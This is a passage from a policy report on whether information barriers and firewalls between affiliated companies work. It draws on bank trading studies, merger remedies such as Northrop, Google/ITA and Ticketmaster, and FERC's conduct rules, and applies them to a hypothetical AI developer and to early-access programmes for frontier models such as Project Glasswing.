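Not every study of banks has found leaks. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) studied investment banks that were advising companies on takeovers and other transactions. They examined trades by the banks' clients and by the desks that buy and sell shares to serve customers. Haselmann and colleagues report that the study found little evidence of informed trading before takeovers or earnings announcements.

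They also argued that their results cast doubt on earlier studies that used coarser data. Many of those studies relied on large US investors' quarterly reports of their holdings. If a fund owned more Birch shares at the end of March than at the end of December, it might have bought them before or after the takeover news in February. Records of individual trades show which. But the German study also used individual trades, and found leaks, so better data cannot fully explain the difference. The two studies also looked at different people. A bank's clients, and the desks that serve them, may have fewer chances to use a secret than traders who choose positions for the bank's own profit.

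#### The shekel market

The study of the Israeli currency market by Lee and colleagues poses a stronger challenge. It concerns the barrier between a bank's currency dealers, who trade with clients, and the investment funds that the same group manages. Dealers learn from their clients' orders where the exchange rate may be heading, and the group's funds could profit from that information.

The study covers about 21 million trades involving the shekel, almost all of those made between January 2019 and March 2024. The traders were the dealers of 46 banking groups and 7,775 funds, most of them independent of any group. Israeli law does not let one holding company own both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, so Israeli regulators do not enforce barriers between them. The barriers in the study belong to foreign banks and are enforced mainly by the SEC. The researchers therefore think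 that banks had little motive to falsify what they reported to Israel's central bank.

To focus on the days when a leak would have been most valuable, the researchers picked out each firm's largest trades, the top 0.1% by value, because traders tend to place larger orders when they have better information. If a dealer making such a trade shares what it knows with a fund in its own group, the fund should trade more than usual that day or soon afterwards. The researchers compared the fund's volume over the 11 trading days centred on the dealer's trade with that of unrelated funds, which neither belong to the dealer's group nor ever trade with the dealer.

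This is the difference-in-differences method again, with unrelated funds as the comparison group instead of other banks' analysts. Public news and market movements affect unrelated funds too, so the comparison removes their effect. The dealer and its affiliated fund might also trade alike because they share a source that unrelated funds lack, such as a research subscription, but then the fund would sometimes trade before the dealer. The researchers therefore checked the days before the large trade and found that affiliated and unrelated funds traded in parallel.

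The table gives the main results from the December 2024 version. They are measured in standard deviations of a fund's own daily trading volume, which show how much that volume normally varies. Standard errors, in brackets, indicate how much an estimate could vary by chance.

| Funds compared with unrelated funds | Barrier? | Rise in trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| In the same group as the dealer | Yes | No detectable rise; at most 0.53 |
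| Regular clients of the dealer | No | 0.76 (0.13) |
| In the same group as another fund that made the large trade | No | 1.80 (0.25) |

Funds behind a barrier showed no detectable response, while the others responded strongly. The result for the walled-off funds is not very precise, because the data could not rule out a rise of up to 0.53 standard deviations, more than two-thirds of the response among clients. The reverse test, of how dealers responded to very large trades by funds, gave a more precise result. Any rise among dealers in the fund's own group was very probably below 0.08 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 0.18 among dealers that regularly traded with the fund. Nathan (2025), a co-author, still listed the study as a working paper in June 2025.

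#### Could the test have missed a leak?

A result of zero could mean that nobody shared information or that the method cannot detect sharing. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities using falsification tests, checks that could have shown the method to be wrong.

The results for client funds are one such check. Earlier research had found that dealers pass information to funds that regularly trade with them, so a method that found no sign of this would be unreliable. Trading with the dealer would itself raise a client's volume, so the researchers left out clients that did so on the day of the large trade or in the next five days. They still found a clear response among the remaining clients.

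The funds without a barrier between them also helped test whether firms in the same group are interested in each other's information, since otherwise a barrier would have nothing to stop. When a fund made an unusually large trade, other funds in its group traded much more than unrelated funds did. The main estimate uses only funds that had no regular dealer in common. Among funds that did have one, the response was 3.15 standard deviations, so a common dealer can make firms appear to share more information than they do.

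The researchers also repeated the comparison using each firm's smallest and middle-sized trades. Client funds did not respond to these, which supports using a trade's size as a guide to the information behind it. The result for affiliated funds also held for hedge funds and other funds, for large and small dealers, and during crises such as the start of the Covid pandemic.

The dealers seem to have kept information from their own affiliates while sharing it with regular clients. A barrier between Halden and Brook could likewise hold perfectly while Halden's sales staff told its largest customers what the next model would do. Crane would then be no worse off than Brook, but small firms that buy little from Halden would be at a disadvantage to both.

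### Why the results conflict

#### Stricter enforcement

Lee and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why their results differ from the German ones, because stricter regulators may since have fixed barriers that used to leak. The German data end in 2017, when regulators were still implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the 2008 financial crisis. The older studies that Lee and colleagues cite as evidence of leaks use data that end in 2013 or earlier, while their own data begin in 2019.

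The dates fit, but US enforcement began before 2018. The legal duty to maintain a barrier dates from 1988, and the cases against Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, described earlier, ended in penalties in 2012 and 2014. Enforcement may well have become stricter or more frequent since then, but that would be a smaller change than going from no enforcement to some, and nobody has directly measured its effect on leaks.

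A German law also provides a rough test of whether tougher rules are enough. It gave banks until July 2016 to move trading for their own profit into a separate subsidiary if that trading exceeded certain limits. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the law. The test is weak because the law had many exceptions and several legal scholars doubted it restricted much. The law also left risk management at the centre of the group, so it would not have closed the indirect route that the researchers suspect.

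There is also some contrary evidence from after the financial crisis. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Kondor and Pintér (2022), which found that funds made higher profits when their affiliated dealers did a larger share of their business with well-connected clients. This suggests that information may have leaked across the same kind of barrier as in the shekel study. But higher profits are less direct evidence than a fund's response to a particular trade, because something else could raise both the dealer's and the fund's profits.

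#### A different barrier and a different market

The studies also tested different barriers. In Germany, confidential information had to pass from a lending department to a trading desk in the same bank, and a risk management department monitored both. In the shekel market, it had to pass between a dealer and an investment fund in the same group, which almost never did business with each other. Over more than five years, the dealers traded a total of $5.51 with funds in their own groups, compared with about $2.8 billion a day with other funds. Staff who have no ordinary reason to talk are easier to separate, and any contact between them looks suspicious.

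The secrets also differed in how long they lasted. A lender may know about a coming takeover for weeks, which leaves time for a careless remark or a change in a trading limit to reveal it. A currency dealer's information is useful for a few days at most, so a fund would have to receive it and act on it quickly. Currency dealers also know whom they are trading with and depend on long relationships, while a bank that wants to hide a share purchase can buy on an exchange.

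Halden and Brook resemble the German case more than the shekel case in most of these respects. Knowledge of an unreleased model stays useful for months, the two companies may cooperate every day, and the parent company's managers oversee both. Their best chance of resembling the shekel case is to cut ordinary contact as well as confidential contact, for example by having Brook buy access to Halden's released models through the same sales channel as Crane.

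#### Leaks too small or too quiet to detect

The shekel study measures how much a fund trades, not how well. If a dealer's tip led a fund to buy dollars when it had planned to sell the same amount, its volume would not change and the test would miss the leak. If a tip led the fund to cancel a trade, its volume would fall. The German study could detect a change of direction because it compared each purchase or sale with the news that followed.

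The shekel test could also miss rare leaks. Its estimate is an average over many funds and days, so a single dealer who regularly tipped off one fund would barely affect it. The focus on very large trades is sensible if the best information leads to the largest orders, but a leak about something else, such as a dealer's internal forecast, might occur on a day with no large trade. The test also looks for a jump in daily volume, which would make it harder to detect trading like that of the German banks, which tended to build positions from many small trades over two weeks.

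Despite these limits, the most reasonable reading of finding no response among walled-off affiliates is that the barrier between dealers and funds stopped the kind of routine sharing that happens elsewhere in these groups. The same test found large responses among clients and among funds with no barrier, so it would have detected walled-off affiliates sharing information in the same way and as often. It is unknown whether the barrier also stopped occasional tips, or whether the barrier between lenders and traders in Germany now works equally well. Repeating the German study with data from after 2018 would help most, because it would apply the same test to the same barrier in a later period.

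### What statistical evidence can do for a regulator

The legal scholar Andrew Tuch, writing before either of these studies appeared, accepted the evidence that barriers often failed and asked why. He blamed the difficulty of proving misuse and weak market discipline, meaning that clients and investors do too little to punish banks whose barriers leak. One reason may be that the victims seldom know about the leaks. The traders in Germany who offered relationship banks worse prices were an exception, but they could protect only themselves.

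Tuch thinks regulators should use statistics both to find leaks and to prove them. If a bank's trades did much better than luck or skill could explain, regulators could treat the pattern as evidence that its barrier had failed, without having to find the email or conversation that carried the secret. He recognises that the approach has limits but considers it promising.

The German study estimated the banks' extra profits and ruled out several innocent explanations, but only after the researchers combined records that two public bodies had kept apart. Its strongest findings concern banks as a group. A pattern across thousands of trades can show that lending relationships lead to better trading on average without showing which of a bank's trades relied on a leak. A court asked to punish one bank would have fewer trades to examine, so chance would be harder to rule out. The problem would be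 worse for Halden and Brook, because a company makes far fewer product decisions than a bank makes trades, so an auditor could infer less from Brook's results alone.

### The cost of keeping people apart

Separation can also drive away good staff. In 2003, US regulators reached an agreement, usually called the Global Settlement, with ten of the country's largest investment banks. The regulators were concerned that research analysts recommended companies' shares too favourably because their banks wanted those companies' business. The settlement separated research from investment banking and, to reduce the motive for bias, barred banks from using investment banking revenue to fund research or pay analysts.

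*Regulations and Brain Drain*, a study by Hai Lu, Franco Wong and others, examined what happened to star analysts, whom professional investors vote the best in their field. Their departure rate at the investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Lu and Wong teach. The rate did not change at firms without investment banking, so the difference-in-differences estimate is an increase of 6.7 percentage points.

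Pay is the most likely reason star analysts left the banks. Earlier research found that analysts' average pay fell from just over $1.1 million in 2001 to about $648,000 in 2005, mostly because commissions and bonuses shrank. Other causes, such as the end of the technology boom, may explain some of that fall. Nearly a third of the stars who left went to hedge funds, private equity firms and other investors, where their research would benefit their employers instead of the banks' clients. Share prices had responded more strongly to the departed stars' reports than to those of their replacements, which suggests that investors were left with worse information.

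The figures measure the harm the reforms did but not how much bias they removed, so they do not show that the settlement was a mistake. The harm also probably came mainly from one kind of separation, the rule that cut the link between analysts' pay and the success of another department. A rule that stops an analyst from seeing a confidential file does not have to reduce the analyst's pay.

Halden would face a similar choice. Its researchers may own shares in the parent company, which gain value when Brook does well, so even those who respect the barrier have some reason to want Brook to win. Paying them in a way that does not depend on Brook would weaken that motive, but some able researchers might then leave for a developer that offered them a share of its whole group's earnings.

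## Firewalls between affiliated companies outside banking

A missile maker needs rocket motors to build its missiles, whereas a bank's traders can do their jobs without the lending department's secrets. If a competitor owns one of the few motor suppliers, the missile maker may have to buy from that competitor and tell it a good deal about the missile. Crane, from the earlier hypothetical, is in a similar position because it builds on Halden's models while competing with Halden's sibling company Brook. Crane needs Halden to protect Crane's secrets and to keep selling it good models on reasonable terms.

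Regulators have faced this double problem in several industries. It often arises from a vertical merger, in which a supplier joins a company that competes with the supplier's customers. Competition authorities can try to block the merger or demand a structural remedy, such as the sale of one of the businesses. They can also allow the merger with a conduct remedy, a set of rules for how the merged company must behave. These rules often include an information barrier, which competition lawyers call a firewall. The three mergers in the table led to such rules, and energy networks and Amazon have faced similar rules without a merger.

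| Case | Essential input | Affiliated business behind the firewall | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketmaster and Live Nation, 2010 | Ticketing for venues | Concert promotion and artist management | US Justice Department, joined by an independent monitor in 2020 |
| Google and ITA, 2011 | Airfare search software | Google's own flight search | US Justice Department |
| Northrop Grumman and Orbital ATK, 2018 | Solid rocket motors | Missile systems | Compliance officer from the US Defense Department |
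| US energy networks, since 1988 | Gas pipelines and power lines | Energy sales | Federal energy regulator |
| Amazon in Europe, 2022 | Online marketplace | Amazon's own shop | Independent trustee reporting to the European Commission |

### Keeping a customer's secrets from its competitor

Northrop Grumman, which builds missile systems, bought Orbital ATK in 2018 for $7.8 billion. Orbital ATK was one of two major US suppliers of solid rocket motors for missiles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, alleged that the purchase would give Northrop the motive and ability to withhold motors from competing missile makers or charge them more. The settlement that the FTC (2018) announced lets Northrop own both businesses but requires a firewall around the motor business. For example, motor engineers who help Boeing prepare a bid must not tell Northrop's missile team about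 Boeing's design.

The firewall makes an exception for above-the-wall staff, a group of executives called the Management Oversight Group, who may see some of a competitor's confidential information. Northrop's chief legal officer must first check that each disclosure complies with the order. The executives may never see the competitor's overall bid price or strategy, and they may not use what they learn to help Northrop's own bid. Boeing wanted the FTC to bar these executives from influencing Northrop's bid at all, but the FTC (2018) replied that this was unnecessary. An executive can therefore read about Boeing's missile and then work on Northrop's bid as long as they do not use the information, a condition that is hard to check.

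Google's purchase of ITA Software raised the same concern about customers' plans. According to the law firm Jones Day (2011), travel sites such as Orbitz and Kayak relied on ITA's program, QPX, to search airline fares and seats. Google was about to launch a competing flight search. The *Final Judgment* (2011) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required a firewall to keep employees who worked on that search day to day from seeing each travel site's QPX settings or its future product and marketing plans. Google could still use data about errors and performance to improve its own fare-search engine, as long as it did not extract an individual customer's settings.

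Google could also move employees freely between the two sides. Employees who had seen a travel site's secrets could rely on their "unaided memory" of them, unless they had memorised them on purpose or meant to evade the judgment. The exemption is realistic because people cannot forget on command, but a similar one would let a Halden employee who remembered Crane's unannounced tax product join Brook and work on a competing product.

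Ticketmaster's clients had a similar worry. Ticketmaster sells tickets for venues and for promoters that compete with Live Nation, so it knows how well their shows sell. The Justice Department allowed the two companies to merge in 2010 under a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce), which limited how staff who promoted concerts or managed artists could use clients' ticketing data.

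Before any authority required it, Amazon barred staff who developed its own-brand products from using data about individual sellers on its marketplace. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that some employees got around this policy by requesting combined figures for products that had only one or two significant sellers. In one such report, on car-boot organisers, a small company accounted for almost all the sales. Amazon said that such conduct would break its rules and opened an internal investigation. Halden could reveal Crane's usage in the same way by giving Brook a summary of how "accounting customers" use its models when Crane is the only large one.

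The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, also alleged in 2020 that sellers' private data flowed directly into the automated software that Amazon's shop used to make business decisions. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it committed not to use the data to compete with sellers, whether through employees or automated tools. The Commission accepted the commitments without finding that Amazon had broken the law. A developer that trained its models on customers' requests could similarly pass on secrets, even if no employee had read the requests.

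### Equal terms and their exceptions

Perfect secrecy would not help Crane if Halden refused to sell it the new model. Most of these cases therefore add a duty to treat outsiders fairly, which a bank's barrier lacks. Northrop must offer its motors and related services to every competitor for a missile contract on non-discriminatory terms. The FTC's replies to Boeing, Raytheon and a rival motor maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, show that how strict this duty is depends heavily on its exceptions.

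Boeing asked the FTC to bar Northrop from charging competitors any fee that it did not also charge its own missile business. The FTC refused, partly because the merger was supposed to save money by letting Northrop supply itself more cheaply. Defense Department rules might also forbid Northrop to pay itself the same fee. Northrop may therefore earn a profit on motors it sells to Boeing, but the order forbids it to use the price to disadvantage Boeing. Someone has to judge whether a given profit is normal or discriminatory.

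Another exception covers new technology. If Northrop's missile business helps pay for an improved motor during a competition for a contract, Northrop may withhold the improvement from the other bidders in that competition. Raytheon feared that Northrop could use a small contribution from its missile business to protect almost any advance. The FTC replied that companies need a reason to invest, and that any improvement of general use would become available to rivals in later competitions. Under a similar exception for AI models, Brook could legally gain a head start by paying for part of Halden's work on reading scanned invoices and then using the result for a whole product cycle before Crane got it.

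Aerojet had the opposite complaint. It feared that missile makers would expect to get Northrop's motors at the low price Northrop charged itself, and would stop asking Aerojet for bids. The FTC thought this unlikely because Northrop could charge a fee. But a duty of equal treatment can still harm the supplier's competitors. A rule that forced Halden to sell to everyone at Brook's internal price would help Crane, but it could take customers from independent developers that have no cheap source of computing power.

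The Google judgment was more detailed about price. It entitled travel sites to fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, judged against what similar sites paid. If Google and a site could not agree on a fee, an arbitrator chose one side's final offer without changing it, which gave both sides a reason to make a moderate offer. Google also had to devote about as much engineering effort to QPX each year as ITA had before the deal, unless licensing revenue fell. Without such a rule, a supplier could honour every contract while letting the product deteriorate.

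However, the judgment mostly required Google to treat its customers equally with one another, rather than with Google itself. It defined "customer" to exclude Google, and allowed Google to keep to itself any feature it developed only for its own services. It also exempted test versions that Google gave to a limited number of customers for a limited time before release. One exception was that if Google obtained information about available seats from an airline for its own flight search, it generally had to include that information in the results for travel sites too.

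A developer could adopt most of this judgment's terms and still give its affiliate a large advantage. For example, Halden could sell the same released models to Crane and Crane's competitors at fair prices while Brook used an unreleased one. To prevent this, an equal-treatment duty would have to name the affiliate as one of the customers and cover unreleased versions.

The Ticketmaster decree addressed a different way of misusing an affiliate. Venues need popular concerts, and Live Nation decides where many of them take place, so the decree forbade it to punish a venue for choosing another ticketing company. Amazon's equal-treatment duty applies to the software that chooses which offer a shopper sees first. Amazon must judge independent sellers' offers by the same criteria as its own, and must show a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery.

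### The energy regulator's Standards of Conduct

The most developed rules of this kind come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines and electricity transmission in the United States. Many companies that own power lines also sell electricity, competing with independent companies that need the same lines. The people who run the lines know about closures and bottlenecks before others in the market do. FERC introduced its Standards of Conduct for gas pipelines in 1988 and extended them to electricity in 1996. The current version dates from 2008.

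Suppose a power line will close for repairs next week, which will raise electricity prices in a nearby city. The standards first sort employees by what they do. Transmission function employees plan or run the lines from day to day, and marketing function employees sell electricity. Many executives, lawyers and support staff belong to neither group, so they can deal with both.

The independent functioning rule requires the two groups to work separately. Sales staff may not help run the lines or have better access to the control centre than an independent seller. These limits should prevent them from learning of the closure by watching a screen there.

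Under FERC's no-conduit rule, above-the-wall staff may have the information, but each of them is responsible for not passing it to the sales team. A lawyer who knows about the closure, for example, may discuss it with the engineers but may not tell the sales team. Contractors and executives may not tell the sales team either.

If somebody tells the sales team anyway, the transparency rule requires the company to publish the information immediately on its website, where every independent seller can read it. If the information belongs to a customer, or could endanger critical infrastructure, the company publishes a notice of the disclosure instead of the content. It must also publish the names of its affiliates that employ sales staff, any facilities they share with transmission staff, and the names of employees who move from one side to the other. An exception lets a salesperson discuss the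 company's own request to use a line, as any other customer could.

The company also has a general duty to treat affiliated and independent customers alike. If it has discretion over a term of service, it must use that discretion in the same way for both.

Publication is the part most worth copying for AI. A bank that discovers a leak can investigate it and discipline someone, but the trader may already have made the profit. Publishing the leaked information removes much of the advantage while it still matters. If a Halden manager told Brook that the next model would launch in March, Halden would have to tell Crane as well. If the leak included details of a dangerous capability, Halden could publish only a notice of the leak, as power companies do for critical infrastructure. The rule works less well when Brook has already used the model. An announcement would not undo six weeks of Brook's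 work, and the closest equivalent would be to give Crane six weeks of access too.

The rule also depends on somebody noticing or admitting the disclosure. FERC can audit companies and impose fines. In 2003 the pipeline company Transco agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had unfairly helped its marketing affiliate. The settlement shows that FERC enforced the standards, but not how many disclosures it missed.

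FERC has also found that a barrier can be too broad. In 2003 it extended the standards to many more kinds of affiliate. An appeals court struck down the extension for gas pipelines in 2006 because FERC had not shown that the additional affiliates were a real problem. The 2008 version separates people by job rather than by employer, partly so that executives can plan for the whole business. This approach might be practical for an AI developer because it could leave shared finance and legal departments in place while preventing Brook's product staff from seeing Halden's release plans.

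### Who checked, and what they found

Northrop's compliance officer can demand any document related to the order. Boeing wanted the officer to also approve motor fees in advance and review Northrop's missile bids before Northrop submitted them. The FTC rejected both proposals, after consulting the Defense Department about the bids, because such reviews could delay weapons purchases or make them more expensive.

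Doubts about the order emerged within about a year. In July 2019 Boeing announced that it would not bid to build the Air Force's new long-range nuclear missile, the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent. Boeing cited concern about Northrop's compliance as one reason, according to Inside Defense's *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC began investigating that October. ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022) reports that Northrop's chief executive rejected the concerns in July 2022. The company still maintains that it complied.

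Boeing had commercial reasons to complain and Northrop had reasons to deny the complaint, so their statements do not settle whether Northrop broke the order. The order was supposed to keep competitors in the contest. Even if Northrop fully complied, the order failed to keep Boeing, one of the most important competitors, because Boeing did not trust it enough to stay. Crane might likewise build on another developer's model, however good Halden's barrier was.

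Northrop Grumman (2026) petitioned to end the order, which was due to last until 2038, arguing that eight new motor makers had entered the market and that the paperwork slowed production. It also pointed out that in 2023 the FTC had allowed L3Harris, another defence company, to buy Aerojet without conditions. Lockheed Martin, a large buyer of motors, opposed the petition, telling Breaking Defense (2026) that ending the order would limit affordable access to motors. In November 2026 the FTC kept the order only for missile competitions involving large motors, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026).

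The petition also shows a possible conflict of interest. The Defense Department, which appoints the compliance officer, has announced plans to buy a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's motor business, Northrop's main established competitor. There is no sign that this has affected the officer's work. But governments buy AI models and sometimes invest in technology companies, so a government monitor for Halden might not be neutral.

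Google had no permanent outside monitor, but it had to submit a compliance plan to the Justice Department for approval. The department could inspect records, interview staff and order an independent audit at Google's expense. Travel sites could complain through a web page, and Google forwarded the complaints to the department twice a year. These powers were strong, but the public could learn little from their use because the judgment required the department to keep what it obtained confidential, except in legal proceedings and a few other cases. The American Antitrust Institute (2011), a research and advocacy group, also noted that the firewall was "modifiable", meaning that Google could ask the department to loosen it by showing how it worked in practice.

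The judgment expired after five years, in 2016. In April 2018 Google closed QPX Express, a version of the service for small businesses, and small companies that had built on it lost access. Competition Policy International reported that large customers kept their access to the data. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that travel partners had shown little interest in QPX Express (*Google Shuts Off Flight Fare Search API*). Vu's *Globetrotting in a Google Run World* connects the closure to the end of the judgment. The timing fits, but Google waited well over a year and may have closed an unpopular product anyway.

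The Ticketmaster decree has the worst record. In December 2019, a few months before it was due to expire, the Justice Department alleged that Live Nation had repeatedly threatened to withhold concerts from venues that chose other ticketing companies. Live Nation denied breaking the decree but agreed to extend it until the end of 2025. The new terms added an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation. In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued to separate Live Nation and Ticketmaster. The alleged violations concerned threats, not ticketing data, so the firewall may have worked even though the decree's other rules failed.

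For Amazon, the main evidence about compliance predates the European commitments. Politico reported in 2021 that a 2015 internal audit had found that about 4,700 employees in Amazon's retail business had unauthorised access to sellers' data. An independent trustee now monitors the commitments, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover if it breaks them. Outsiders cannot tell from the commitments alone whether the barrier now works.

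### How often conduct remedies work

The most systematic official evidence is the FTC's 2017 study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012. It covered 89 orders and examined 50 closely, mainly by interviewing the merged companies, their competitors and their customers. The agency judged that more than 80% of the 50 had maintained or restored competition. Only four of the 50 concerned vertical mergers, the type that most resembles Halden and Brook, and the FTC counted all four as successes.

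Four successes in four cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the true success rate. If conduct remedies worked only 60% of the time, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that four randomly chosen cases all succeeded. The FTC was also judging its own decisions, and it asked whether competition had survived, not whether information had crossed a firewall. Its answer doesn't settle whether the firewalls worked, because competition might survive a few leaks or decline for other reasons even if a firewall held.

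The economist John Kwoka was more pessimistic in a 2015 book that combined earlier studies of prices after mergers. He found that prices rose more after mergers with conduct remedies than after those in which the companies had to sell a business. But he had only a few dozen mergers to study, and only a handful had conduct remedies. Most were between direct competitors, so the result may not apply to a supplier and its customer. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, criticised the book for drawing broad conclusions from so few cases.

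The case against conduct remedies therefore depends more on an argument about motives than on counting. Kwoka and Diana Moss, then at the American Antitrust Institute, argued in 2011 that a conduct remedy leaves a company with an incentive to favour its affiliate while ordering it to act as if it had none. Their examples included the Google and Ticketmaster decrees. The company also knows much more about its business than the monitor does, and can look for conduct that the rules do not cover. In a 2025 statement that Northrop quoted in its petition, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson similarly wrote that such remedies are "often difficult or impossible for the Commission to enforce effectively".

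The Northrop and Live Nation cases fit this argument better than they fit the FTC's perfect score. But failures attract more attention than successes, so a few famous cases are not a fair sample either. The evidence suggests that a firewall between affiliates can work, but nobody knows how often it does.

### Removing the motive instead

Structural separation avoids having to police a company against its own interests. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 largely kept US commercial banks, which take deposits, from issuing and trading securities. Congress repealed much of it in 1999, and banks relied more on internal barriers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress restored part of the separation through the Volcker Rule, which bars banks from most short-term trading for their own profit.

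Paul Volcker, the former central bank chairman who proposed the rule, doubted that barriers could withstand the pressure for profit and personal pay. A bank with no trading desk of this kind has nobody to tip off, so the regulator does not need to prove that a conversation took place. *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks*, by Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, supports the rule because the study found that banks trading in their clients' shares made unusually high profits. The study's data end in 2016, little more than a year after the rule took full effect, so they cannot show whether the rule reduced those profits.

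Even the Volcker Rule allows information barriers. Banks may still trade to serve customers, to reduce their own risks and for several other purposes. If such a trade creates a conflict with a client, the bank may rely on an information barrier or tell the client in time to avoid the harm. According to Avci and colleagues, a bank may not rely on a barrier if it knows, or reasonably should know, that the client may be harmed anyway. Under a similar rule for Halden, evidence that a barrier was failing would count even before anyone had proved a particular leak.

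European reformers preferred a softer separation. An expert group led by Erkki Liikanen, then the governor of Finland's central bank, proposed in 2012 that banks move risky trading into a separate company within the same group. Liikanen criticised the Volcker Rule as too narrow and too radical. The European Commission proposed a common law on bank structure in 2014 but later withdrew it, leaving the matter to national laws such as the German one described earlier. A separate subsidiary can protect depositors from trading losses, but it does less to prevent favouritism, because the same parent still profits from both companies and appoints their managers. Halden and Brook are already separate companies in this sense.

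For an AI group, full separation would mean selling Brook or keeping it out of markets where Halden's customers compete. This would remove the parent's reason to prefer Brook, but it would also end any real savings from working together, which the FTC wanted to preserve at Northrop. It would not guarantee Crane equal access, because a newly independent Brook could offer Halden money, useful data or a large order in return for early use of the next model. Only a duty to offer Crane the same terms would prevent that.

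## Early access for customers, investors and joint ventures

Companies outside a developer's group can also get its models early. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave unreleased models to selected customers, and both set up consulting businesses with outside investors. OpenAI reportedly offered some of those investors early access too. The developers, and later the US government, chose who received the models, so any advantage came from that choice rather than from a leak.

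### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Four are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft), two design chips (NVIDIA and Broadcom), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it was announced.

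At least four of the partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) have invested in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models. All three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and Anthropic has since released a security product that scans code for flaws. None of these companies controls Anthropic, so they are commercial partners rather than affiliates.

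These ties do not show that Anthropic favoured its investors, because any list of companies whose software billions of people use would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But an outsider cannot tell from Anthropic's list whether a tie helped a less obvious candidate get early access.

Partners received the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own and open-source code for flaws, or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use across the project and asked partners to share lessons with each other where they could. It also promised to publish a report on the lessons within 90 days.

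Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

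Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a safer version of Mythos. By then, the launch partners had a head start of at least two months. That lead grew because the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline within days. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government let a small group of security and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable.

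In October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with a programme that security teams can apply to join. It has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to one called Specialized Access. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models and reduces the automatic blocks on security work. The tiers will include new models as they arrive, but Anthropic did not say whether members would get them before the public.

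### GPT-5.6 Sol and the White House list

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller than Glasswing. It began on June 26, 2026, with about 20 partners, and the US government approved each one, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a milder account, in which OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI did not publicly name the partners.

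The preview was also short. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported on July 8 that OpenAI had received permission for a full release, which would make the head start about two weeks. But OpenAI's partners could do more with their access than Glasswing's could. OpenAI did not limit them to security work, and it wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal use. A partner could therefore spend those two weeks building a product to sell.

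OpenAI accepted the arrangement reluctantly. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others.

The process grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed in June. Under the order, officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access, after which the developer and the government jointly select "trusted partners" for early access (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order calls the framework voluntary and bars its use to create a licensing requirement.

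Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lists protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk during the period of government access. These resemble parts of an information barrier and could stop an official from passing a developer's secrets to a competitor. However, they do not determine who becomes a trusted partner, and that decision creates the head start.

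Accounts differ on who makes that decision. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies are meant to find and fix software flaws. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could access new models, and that programmes like Glasswing would need explicit approval for their partners. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies decide on timing and scope. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer that has just watched the government block a competitor's models has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

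The criteria for joining the list are also unclear. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month earlier, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, published at about the same time as the CBS report, suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

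Large companies had seen the framework, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy therefore helps established companies, and reported that a coalition from the political left and right wanted the framework published. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, had complained in June that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

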